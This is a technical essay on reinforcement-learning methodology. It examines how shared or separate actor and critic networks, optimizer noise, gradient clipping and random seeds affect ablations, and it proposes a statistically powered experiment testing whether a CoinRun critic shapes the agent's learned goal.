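Suppose a shared weight w sets how strongly a visible coin activates a feature. When a coin is visible, the value estimate V is c·w and the log-odds of jumping are a·w. At the start, w = 0.1, a = 0.1 and c = 1, the return G averages 1, and jumping is better than not jumping by 0.2. The value loss, ½(V − G)², pushes w up by an average of (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 per unit of step size. The actor's average push is p(1 − p) × 0.2 × a, or about 0.005, where p is the probability of jumping. Over 99% of the initial push on w therefore comes from the value loss. The gradient for a is proportional to w, so once w has reached 1, each update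 to a is ten times as large as at the start. Without the value loss, the actor would learn to jump for coins much more slowly, even if it received the same advantages.

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, compared shared and separate networks for the policy and critic on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels that includes CoinRun. They call sharing critical in these games, but often unnecessary when the input has few dimensions. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same result as a drastic drop in performance when the networks were separate, with no sign of progress on many games. They attribute this to policy gradients being sparse and noisy, while the value loss gives the early layers a denser signal.

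Their own algorithm, PPG, uses separate networks but adds a second value head to the actor's network. After every 32 rounds of ordinary training, it trains this head on stored data, with a KL penalty that keeps the action probabilities close to what they were. The head's output never enters the advantages, so it affects the actor only through the features they share. PPG learned faster than a well-tuned PPO in nearly every game. Part of this gain may come from the amount of data, since *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the extra phase trains on data from all the rounds since the previous extra phase.

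### When the value loss teaches the wrong features

The critic's features can also harm the actor. Raileanu and Fergus give an example from the game Ninja, in which two levels start with equivalent screens that call for the same move. A trained PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so discounting gives the two screens different values. To predict these values, the critic has to distinguish the levels, perhaps by their background color. A policy that relies on such features may fail on new levels.

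They therefore trained separate networks and gave the actor's network a head that predicts advantages instead of values. The resulting method is called DAAC, and IDAAC adds a penalty on features that reveal which of two screens came first. The scores are averages over all 16 games and ten seeds, with PPO set to 100:

| Method | What else trains the actor's features | Training levels | New levels |
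|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value loss, in a shared network | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | Value loss, in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | Advantage prediction | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | Advantage prediction and the penalty | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Raileanu and Fergus write that DAAC and IDAAC did best on both training and new levels, but in their own results PPG scored higher on the training levels. In a more controlled test on four games, they kept the separate networks and changed only the actor's extra head, so that it predicted values instead of advantages, and performance on new levels fell. A separate critic supplied the advantages in both versions, so the drop is evidence that the loss used to train the actor's features matters by itself.

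Their other evidence is weaker. Among PPO agents trained on between 200 and 10,000 levels, those with a higher value loss did better on new levels. But training on more levels both makes values harder to predict and helps the policy generalize, so the correlation doesn't show that accurate value prediction hurt generalization.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compared the features PPO learns when the actor and critic share them with those it learns when each has its own. A separate actor's features contained 20% less information than shared features about which training level the agent was in, and 23% more about which action led from one screen to the next. A separate critic's features contained 35% more information about the level and 48% less about the action. Some specialization is unavoidable.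 In the paper's theoretical example of an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line, the actor needs to know only whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs to know how many parts are left.

Garcin and colleagues' PPO with separate networks outperformed shared networks with four times as many parameters, which seems to contradict the failure of separate networks that Cobbe and colleagues found. The number of passes over each batch may explain much of this. Garcin and colleagues trained the shared network for three passes, but they trained the separate actor for one and the separate critic for nine. Cobbe and colleagues found that PPO did best with three passes while PPG's actor needed only one, and concluded that PPO's extra passes help because they train the critic more. The gain from separate networks could therefore come partly from a better-trained critic.

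### Partly shared networks and noisy gradients

The policy and critic can also share only some of their layers. *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Nafi, Ali and Hsu, 2024) compared sharing all 15 convolutional layers, the first ten, the first five and none. Across the Procgen games, with five seeds each, sharing ten layers gave the best average over the middle half of the runs. Sharing five did worse, although it separates the networks more.

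Only full separation worked in Plunder, where a bar on the screen shows the time left. Gradient maps suggested that the partly shared actor relied on the whole time bar, which is mainly useful for predicting returns. However, the four versions differ in more than their degree of separation, because the fully separate one also had an advantage head and trained its two networks in separate phases.

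Noise can travel in the other direction, from the actor's loss to the critic's features. In *DNA*, Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) measured the length of the noise in each gradient relative to the true gradient. At the end of training on three Atari games, this ratio for single examples was 220.5 for the policy and 17.5 for the value function. In a minibatch of 2,048, the ratios fall to about 4.9 and 0.4, so the policy gradient is still mostly noise while the value gradient is mostly signal.

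They also trained one network to learn two unrelated functions and added noise to the targets for the first. With enough noise, the network's accuracy on the second function fell too. This didn't happen with two separate networks or in shallower networks. Adding noise to the critic's output in a shared network could therefore also damage the critic's own features, making the intervention stronger than the experimenter's chosen σ indicates.

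DNA, the method built on this, uses separate networks and then trains the actor's network to reproduce the critic's values. Leaving out this last phase lowered the scores. DNA clearly beat a PPO with about the same number of parameters on five other Atari games, but it also uses a λ of 0.8 for the actor and 0.95 for the critic's targets, so the separate networks aren't the only possible reason for its higher scores.

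### Giving every arm the same feature training

To see whether this route matters, the experimenter can compare the sizes of the policy and value gradients on the shared layers. If the value gradient is much larger, freezing the critic will probably remove most of the training those layers receive. A direct test is to block the value gradient at the last shared layer while still training the value head and calculating advantages as before. If the policy changes, the cause isn't a direct change to the advantages. They may still have changed indirectly, because the critic may predict less well once its features stop learning from returns.

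Giving the actor and critic separate networks removes this route but may leave the actor without useful features. For agents that learn from images, a better remedy is a second critic, like PPG's extra head, that trains the actor's layers in the same way in every arm. The altered critic sits in its own network and affects only the advantages.

PPG computes the second critic's targets with GAE, so when λ is below 1, an altered critic would also alter those targets. DNA uses the critic's outputs as the targets, so every error in them would pass directly into the actor's features. Using observed returns as the targets avoids both problems. The choice of second critic can also affect how the agent generalizes, as the test with two kinds of head showed, so the results may not hold for agents trained with a different head.

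In CoinRun, the actor and critic that Langosco and colleagues trained shared a large convolutional part. The value loss may have trained those layers to detect the end wall, and the actor could then have used that feature. If fewer agents went to the wall after retraining with the whole critic frozen, that would not establish that the critic's advantages had caused the original agents to go there.

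### How Adam responds to noise

Most of these programs use Adam, an optimizer that sets the step for each weight separately. It keeps a running average of the weight's gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the gradient has mean g and noise with standard deviation s, the average step is roughly

α · g / √(g² + s²)

where α is the learning rate. With g = 1, the average step is 0.32α at s = 3 and 0.10α at s = 10. Plain gradient descent would give the same average step in both cases. A noisier critic can therefore slow the actor to a third of its speed, even at λ = 1, where it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Standardizing the advantages doesn't add to this effect, because it scales g and s alike.

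Adam can also change the direction of the update. The baseline proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the gradient and not the step that Adam computes from it. Suppose two weights both have an average gradient of 1, and an altered critic raises the noise from 3 to 10 for only one of them. Their average steps were equal, but now that weight's step is about a third of the other's, which turns the update by 27 degrees.

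After an intervention, Adam's averages still reflect the old gradients. With the usual settings, the average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand updates. If value gradients in shared layers were ten times as large as policy gradients, the average would take about 4,600 updates after a freeze to fall to the policy's own level. Until then, the actor's steps in those layers would be too small.

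A sign of this effect in the logs is that Adam's average of squared gradients rises while the actor's weights move less over a hundred updates. A control run with plain gradient descent can show whether Adam's rescaling is responsible. Larger batches reduce the noise. Separate optimizers keep value gradients out of the actor's averages, but only if the networks are also separate. When Nafi and colleagues used two optimizers on networks that shared some layers, the program updated those layers twice.

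### One gradient limit for two losses

Many programs shorten any gradient that is longer than a set limit, such as the 0.5 used by Garcin and colleagues. If a program adds the actor's and critic's losses and applies one limit to the combined gradient, a large critic loss shrinks the actor's update even when the networks share no layers.

For example, a policy gradient of length 0.3 and a value gradient of length 0.4 have a combined length of 0.5, so the limit changes nothing. If the value gradient grows to 6, the combined length is about 6.01, and the program multiplies both gradients by 0.083, which shrinks the policy gradient to 0.025. Freezing the critic removes the value gradient and restores the policy gradient to 0.3, twelve times as long, without any change in the advantages.

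Adam would cancel this factor if it were the same in every batch, but value errors are largest in unusual batches, so those batches lose the most influence. If a critic has trained on few examples of coins on ledges, it will make large errors when the agent reaches one, and the limit will then weaken the updates that could train the actor to collect them.

The experimenter should log the actor's gradient norm before and after clipping, along with the value loss. If clipping shrinks the actor's gradient most when the value loss is high, the networks need separate limits. Lowering the weight of the value loss also helps, but in a shared network it changes the features. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the features may suit value prediction better than choosing actions if the critic's loss dominates, and the critic may become inaccurate if the actor's loss does.

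### Clipping and early stopping

The probability ratio that PPO clips starts each update at 1. Larger advantages move the ratio to its clipping limits in fewer passes, so they can cut an update short.

In this example, the one-weight policy starts at p = 0.5 and chooses L, and training makes three passes over the batch with a step size of 0.1. With an advantage of 1, each pass adds about 0.05 to the log-odds, or 0.15 in total, and the ratio stays well below 1.2. Adding noise of +10 or −10, drawn once and reused in every pass, makes the advantage 11 or −9. The first pass then changes the log-odds by +0.55 or −0.45, which takes the ratio past its upper or lower limit, so the later passes have no effect. The average change is 0.05, a third of the change without noise, although the average advantage is still 1.

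Some programs also end an update when the KL divergence from the old policy exceeds a target. With four planned passes and a target of 0.02, the clean update finishes all four with a divergence of about 0.005, but the noisy one stops after the first. If the program trains the policy and the critic in the same loop, the critic's training on that batch stops too, and the critic gets only a quarter of its usual updates. Adding noise to the critic's output could then make the critic itself worse.

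To detect these effects, the experimenter needs to record the share of clipped actions, the KL divergence and the number of completed passes for each arm. Training the actor with a single step per batch removes both effects, because the ratio is still 1 when the program computes the gradient. The critic can still make several passes. Cobbe and colleagues replaced clipping with a fixed KL penalty in PPG and got very similar results, but they suspect clipping matters more when rewards are poorly scaled. An altered critic can also make the advantages poorly scaled, so the penalty may not solve the problem.

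### Matching the size of the policy's steps

The experimenter can also adjust the actor's learning rate so that each update changes the policy by the same KL divergence in every arm. This tests whether an altered critic matters only because it makes the updates larger or smaller.

Divergence includes random movement, so arms with equal divergence can make unequal progress. In the Adam example, each step also has a random part of about 0.22α at both noise levels, so the typical step is 0.38α at s = 3 and 0.25α at s = 10. Raising the noisier arm's learning rate by half makes the typical steps equal, but the useful part of its step is then 0.15α, compared with 0.32α in the other arm. Matching the useful part would take about three times the original rate, which would also triple the random movement. Running the altered arm at all three rates shows whether its policy differs from the intact arm's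 at every step size or only when learning is slow.

### Checking a published ablation

An ablation is an experiment that removes or alters one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. These checks apply to any ablation of a critic. Many of the details needed for them appear only in a paper's appendix or code. A failed check leaves open another explanation for the result, but it doesn't mean the critic had no effect. For instance, the comparison of shared and separate networks by Garcin and colleagues fails the third check.

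| Check | If it fails, the difference may come from |
|---|---|
| The altered run has a control that starts from the same checkpoint and continues without the change | Further training |
| The same losses and targets train the actor's features in every arm | Lost or different features |
| The actor makes the same number of passes in every arm, and so does the critic unless its training is the intervention | More or less training |
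| λ, the discount and any standardization of advantages are the same | A different advantage estimator or a weaker signal |
| The actor has its own optimizer and gradient limit | The size of the critic's loss |
| The paper reports the actor's KL divergence per update, or tests several learning rates in each arm | Longer or shorter steps |
| The share of clipped actions and the number of completed passes are similar | Clipping or early stopping |
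| The claim includes effects on exploration, or the arms trained on comparable data | Different training data |
| The outcome matches the claim, with test levels that separate the goals if the claim is about goals | Slower learning or lower competence |

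## Seeds, sample size and a complete worked design

Two agents trained with the same code, settings and kind of critic can still learn different policies, because each run depends on random numbers. The seed, which initializes the random number generator, determines the actor's initial weights, the levels the agent encounters and the actions it samples. An experimenter can attribute a difference between policies to the critic only if it is larger than changing the seed alone would produce.

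### How much intact runs differ

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of TRPO on HalfCheetah that differed only in their seeds. Split into two groups of five, the runs gave significantly different learning curves (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, also found a significant difference between two groups of five DDPG runs (p = 0.031), although both groups used exactly the same program.

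Average scores can also hide separate groups of runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and soft actor-critic 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. On one pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and their scores fell outside one standard deviation of the mean.

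The random seed can change which goal an agent learns, even when the agent remains competent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a small maze. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line, others preferred the gem, and most still found their way quickly. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect it through either color channel, and the seed seems to determine which. A researcher who trained one agent with an intact critic and one with an altered critic could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the critic.

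The sample size is therefore the number of trained agents. Testing one agent on 1,000 levels measures its success rate with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, but doesn't show how much success rates vary between seeds.

Colas and colleagues suggest checking the planned statistical test using only intact runs. The experimenter splits the runs at random into two groups, applies the test, and repeats this a thousand times. A test with a 5% false-positive rate should give a false positive in about 5% of the splits. On their DDPG runs, a test based on bootstrapping (resampling the runs with replacement) gave false positives about 10% of the time when the groups were small.

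### Pairing runs by seed

If a lucky seed raises the score whichever critic the agent has, comparing runs with the same seed removes some of the luck. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the outcome in the two arms, and ρ the correlation between runs that share a seed. With n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀) / n

When both conditions have the same standard deviation, pairing runs by seed gives the same precision as 1/(1 − ρ) times as many independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between paired results. A correlation of 0.5 therefore doubles the effective sample size. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in a simulated economy where a learned government policy either could or could not pay a basic income. With 22 pairs, the estimated effect on wealth inequality under one objective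 was −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it.

Correlations this high are unlikely in an experiment on critics. Sharma suggests that each seed led to one of a few tax regimes, and that adding the basic income caused only a small adjustment within that regime. By contrast, an altered critic changes the actor from the first update, and the agents with the original and altered critics then collect different data.

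In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, changed one copy slightly and trained both with identical random numbers. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the copies diverge, but the same change later did not. They used supervised learning, where both copies see the same data. Two agents could diverge faster, because each agent's actions affect the data it learns from.

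Reusing a seed may not reproduce a run, even without any intervention. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained the same Atari agent twice with each of 100 seeds and found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores. They attribute this to GPUs, which don't always carry out calculations in the same order.

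Deterministic software and separate random streams for levels, actions and batches can preserve some of the pairing. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) describes tying each random draw to an event instead of to its place in a sequence. In CoinRun, the tenth episode could then use the same level in both arms, even if one agent took longer over the first nine. The paper also shows by counterexample that shared random draws do not always reduce variance. Pairing makes the comparison less precise if the two arms' results are negatively correlated.

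The safest assumption when planning full training runs is that the correlation is zero. Any higher correlation will make the comparison more precise than planned. Pairing adds little work even if the correlation is zero, because the runs are needed anyway.

### Intervals from a few runs

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for every result. They ran several algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to see what a typical study would have reported. Rankings based on a few runs were unreliable. For example, one algorithm showed no significant advantage over another in 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed that it was better.

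Bootstrapped intervals are unreliable with few runs. Pooling the games gave good intervals from about ten runs per game, but an interval for a single game needed at least 20 to 30. CoinRun is a single game, so it needs at least 20 to 30 runs. Colas and colleagues also advise against bootstrapping with fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the arms to have different variances. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that even 30 runs can be too few if the results are heavily skewed.

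Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs. This gives stable scores, but it could hide a change in the agents' goals. If an altered critic made one agent in five pursue the coin, the interquartile mean might discard all of those runs, so an experiment on goals should plot every run and report the ordinary mean.

The arms' intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, so the experimenter needs an interval for the difference itself. They should also test each run's final policy, because picking the best checkpoint raises the score by luck. The developers of one Atari agent reported its best evaluation score. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older agent the same way, it scored far above the newer agent's published result.

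### How many runs to train

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size. For a difference Δ, equal standard deviations σ and the usual 5% two-sided test, 80% power requires about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

runs per arm. With Δ = 5 percentage points and σ = 10, this comes to 63. With pairing, the factor of 2 becomes 2(1 − ρ), so at a correlation of 0.5 the experiment needs 32 pairs, or 64 runs in total instead of 126. A t-test needs one or two more runs per arm than the formula gives.

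| Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation within pairs | Runs per arm to detect 5 points | Smallest difference 32 seeds can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 63 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 32 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 0 | 1,005 | 28.0 |

The first row matches the calculation in *What Broke & Why* for training language models, where the standard deviation was about 5 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99 seeds per arm. The last row describes agents that split into two groups, where half run past the coin in 90% of test levels and the other half do so in 10%.

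The standard deviation has to come from a pilot, and a small pilot can give a misleading estimate. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a pilot of five runs could make seven runs per arm seem sufficient when the experiment needed 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

Testing several arms raises the chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With five tests and a correlation of 0.5, this raises the required number of pairs from 32 to 47. Researchers can use fewer pairs by naming one main comparison in advance and testing the others in a fixed order, stopping at the first non-significant result.

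### Showing that a critic made no difference

Agarwal et al. and Colas et al. both stress that a non-significant result isn't evidence of no effect. The interval may include both zero and differences large enough to matter.

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the arms differ by enough to matter. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference too small to matter, and concludes that the arms are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin of zero. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a difference above the positive margin and one to rule out a difference below the negative margin.

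With a margin of 5 points, σ = 10 and 32 pairs at a correlation of 0.5, the interval extends about 3 points either way, so the estimated difference must be within 2 points of zero to establish equivalence. If the critic has no effect, this will happen about three times in four. At zero correlation it will happen about one time in four, and 80% power takes 69 runs per arm. Establishing equivalence can therefore take more runs than detecting an effect.

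### A proposed test of the CoinRun critic

The study proposed below would use these tools to test whether a critic's preference for the end wall makes a CoinRun policy run right. Langosco and colleagues examined a trained actor and critic without retraining either, but other researchers may since have run a study like this one.

The standard training levels can't be used to answer the question, because the coin is always at the wall. The proposed study therefore moves the coin to a ledge off the main route in a small share of training levels, the same share in every arm. Trial runs at 0.5%, 1% and 2% (the share Langosco and colleagues tried) would help find the threshold at which intact agents begin to pursue the coin.

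The ledge makes accidental collection less likely. The baseline agent in *CoinRun* collected more than half of the randomly placed coins by cycling at random through three rightward moves.

A wall critic could train an actor to ignore these coins. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and arrives five steps after the agent decides to climb the ledge, with no discounting. The critic gives 0.9 to every state because each seems to lead to a reward at the wall. At λ = 0.95, the target for climbing is 0.9(1 − 0.95⁵) + 0.95⁵ = 0.98. If the agent runs on instead, it reaches a wall with no coin and stays there until time runs out, while the critic continues to predict a reward. That target is about 0.90. The true values are 1 and 0, but the targets differ by only 0.08, and a critic whose values rise towards the wall could shrink or reverse that gap. At λ = 1, the targets are the observed returns, so the gap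 is 1.

A critic that kept training would learn that nothing happens at an empty wall, so the study freezes it. These are the six arms:

| Arm | Critic the actor learns from | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Its own, trained alongside it | 0.95 |
| Wall critic | Frozen final critic from a run with every coin at the wall | 0.95 |
| Coin critic | Frozen final critic from a run with coins in random positions | 0.95 |
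| Matched noise | Its own, with fresh noise in the baseline that makes updates as variable as with the wall critic | 0.95 |
| Wall critic, full returns | The same frozen wall critic | 1 |
| Batch mean | The average return of the batch | 1 |

Every actor starts from new weights. The main comparison is between the wall critic and the coin critic at λ = 0.95. Both critics are frozen and come from other runs, so the effects of freezing and of the mismatch with the actor should largely cancel.

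The other settings can follow Langosco and colleagues, with a discount of 0.999, rollouts of 256 steps and 200 million steps per run, except for the safeguards from the last section. The actor and critic have separate networks, optimizers and gradient limits, and the actor has an extra value head. The program scales rewards and advantages by fixed numbers, and adjusts the wall and coin critics' values to have the same average and spread on a fixed set of screens.

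### Checks before the main runs

The runs that supply the wall critics also show whether the new program still produces the original behaviour. If these agents don't run past the coin in test levels, the experiment has no behaviour to explain. Their critics must also favour the wall, which the experimenter can test with screens that do and don't show a coin, and the coin critics must respond to the coin.

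The agent has no memory, so neither critic can distinguish a coin the agent has passed from one still ahead. The two critics should differ mostly when a coin is visible or when the agent stands at an empty wall. If their values hardly differ on those screens, we can't use the comparison to answer the question.

The main outcome is the run-right share, the percentage of 1,000 new test levels in which an agent misses a coin on a ledge and reaches the end. The experimenter also reports how often each agent collects the coin and how often it dies or gets stuck. Running the same levels with an invisible coin shows how often the agent touches the coin by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran a similar check in their maze, where agents stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time.

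The first 20 intact runs can serve as a pilot to estimate the standard deviation, because the intact arm isn't part of the main comparison. If the agents split into two groups, as in the last row of the power table, 32 seeds will detect only very large effects. This is a real risk near the threshold, where small random differences could decide which goal an agent learns. In that case, a different share of ledge levels might be better, even if the average effect is smaller.

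### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives predictions for the run-right share. "Same" means equivalent within 5 points.

| Arm | The critic passes on its preference | Only noise in the updates matters | The critic doesn't affect the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Lower than with the wall critic | Different from the wall critic | Same as the other arms at λ = 0.95 |
| Wall critic, λ = 0.95 | Higher than with the coin critic | Same as the coin critic, if both give equally noisy updates | Same as intact |
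| Coin critic, λ = 0.95 | Lower than with the wall critic | Same as the wall critic, on the same condition | Same as intact |
| Matched noise | Same as intact | Same as the wall critic | Same as intact |
| Wall critic, λ = 1 | Same as the batch mean | Different from the batch mean, if its updates are more or less noisy | Same as the batch mean |
| Batch mean | Same as the wall critic at λ = 1 | Different from the wall critic at λ = 1, on the same condition | Same as the wall critic at λ = 1 |
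| **Result that would refute it** | Wall and coin critics are equivalent at λ = 0.95, although their values differ on the screens the agents saw | Wall and coin critics lead to different shares with equally noisy updates | Wall and coin critics lead to different shares, with similar failure rates and training returns |

Because λ has effects of its own, the experimenter shouldn't directly compare arms with different λ. With a seventh arm that uses the coin critic at λ = 1, the experimenter could test more directly whether the difference between the two critics depends on bootstrapping.

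A difference between the wall and coin critics would show that the critic's values can affect the agent's goal, but the preference for the wall might not be the cause. The coin critics come from agents that visited different places, so they may differ in other ways, such as how steeply their values rise along a level. The 32 wall critics will probably vary in how strongly they favour the wall. If agents trained with the critics that favour it most also run right most often, that would support the preference as the cause, although it would only be a correlation.

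### From the numbers to a verdict

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points, pairing gives no benefit, and the agents run right in 61% of test levels with the wall critic and 49% with the coin critic. The difference is 12 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 17. If failure rates are similar and the updates are equally noisy, this refutes the claims that only noise matters and that the critic doesn't affect the goal.

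Suppose that at λ = 1 the run-right share is 1.5 points higher with the wall critic than with the batch mean. The 90% interval, −2.7 to 5.7, extends beyond the margin. The study would then have good evidence that the critic's values affected the goal, but it wouldn't have established that the wall critic is harmless at λ = 1. The experimenter shouldn't widen the margin to 6 after seeing this result, but could plan from the start for 69 seeds in these two arms.

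Suppose instead that the wall and coin critics differ by only 0.5 points at λ = 0.95. The 90% interval is −3.7 to 4.7, so the two arms are equivalent, meaning that the critic's preference for the wall has no effect of 5 points or more in this setup. That wouldn't show that critics never affect goals, because the coin's reward might have been strong enough here to override the critic.

If the main interval ran from −2 to 8, neither claim would have support and the study would need more seeds. Adding seeds until the result becomes significant raises the rate of false positives, so the plan should state in advance when the experimenter may look at the data and how many runs they may add.

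### Cost and cheaper versions

Six arms with 32 seeds each make 192 runs. At 200 million steps per run, the total is 38.4 billion steps. Langosco and colleagues report about 30 hours per run on a V100, an older graphics processor. At that rate, the full design takes 5,760 processor-hours, or 30 days on eight processors. Separate networks would increase this time.

Training the frozen critics takes another 64 runs, one wall critic and one coin critic for each of the 32 seeds, which brings the total to 51.2 billion steps and about 40 days. Using each critic for four seeds would cut the extra runs to 16. But agents that learn from the same critic aren't independent, so each arm would have closer to eight independent observations than 32.

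A version with only the wall and coin critics at λ = 0.95 needs half as many steps, 25.6 billion including the runs that supply the critics. It is enough to answer the main question but provides no evidence on noise or bootstrapping.

The small maze takes far less compute. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed its size at five by five and removed dead ends, which cut a training run from 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes. All 256 runs would take about a week on one GPU, so the experimenter could use many more seeds. The maze would need a goal that is usually in one corner, like the cheese in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues.

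The drawback is that a trained agent reaches its goal in about four steps. At λ = 0.95, a reward four steps away keeps 81% of its weight, which leaves the critic little influence. In the earlier CoinRun example the reward kept 17%, and matching that here would require a λ of about 0.64. The result might not carry over to long levels, where an agent passes many obstacles before it sees the coin.

A gridworld in which the agent receives its coordinates would take even less compute, making thousands of seeds practical. The experimenter could write the wall and coin critics by hand, so no runs would be needed to produce them and they would differ only in the intended way. But the agent would no longer have to learn what a coin looks like, and CoinRun agents may run right partly because running right is easier to learn than recognizing the coin.

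Short forks from a saved intact actor can be trained in the original game. At 2 million steps per fork, six arms with 32 seeds each take 384 million steps, 1% of the full study's training. Pairing should also work better over so few updates. A fork can show the direction in which each critic changes a partly trained policy, but not whether the change would last through the remaining training or what a new actor would have learned.
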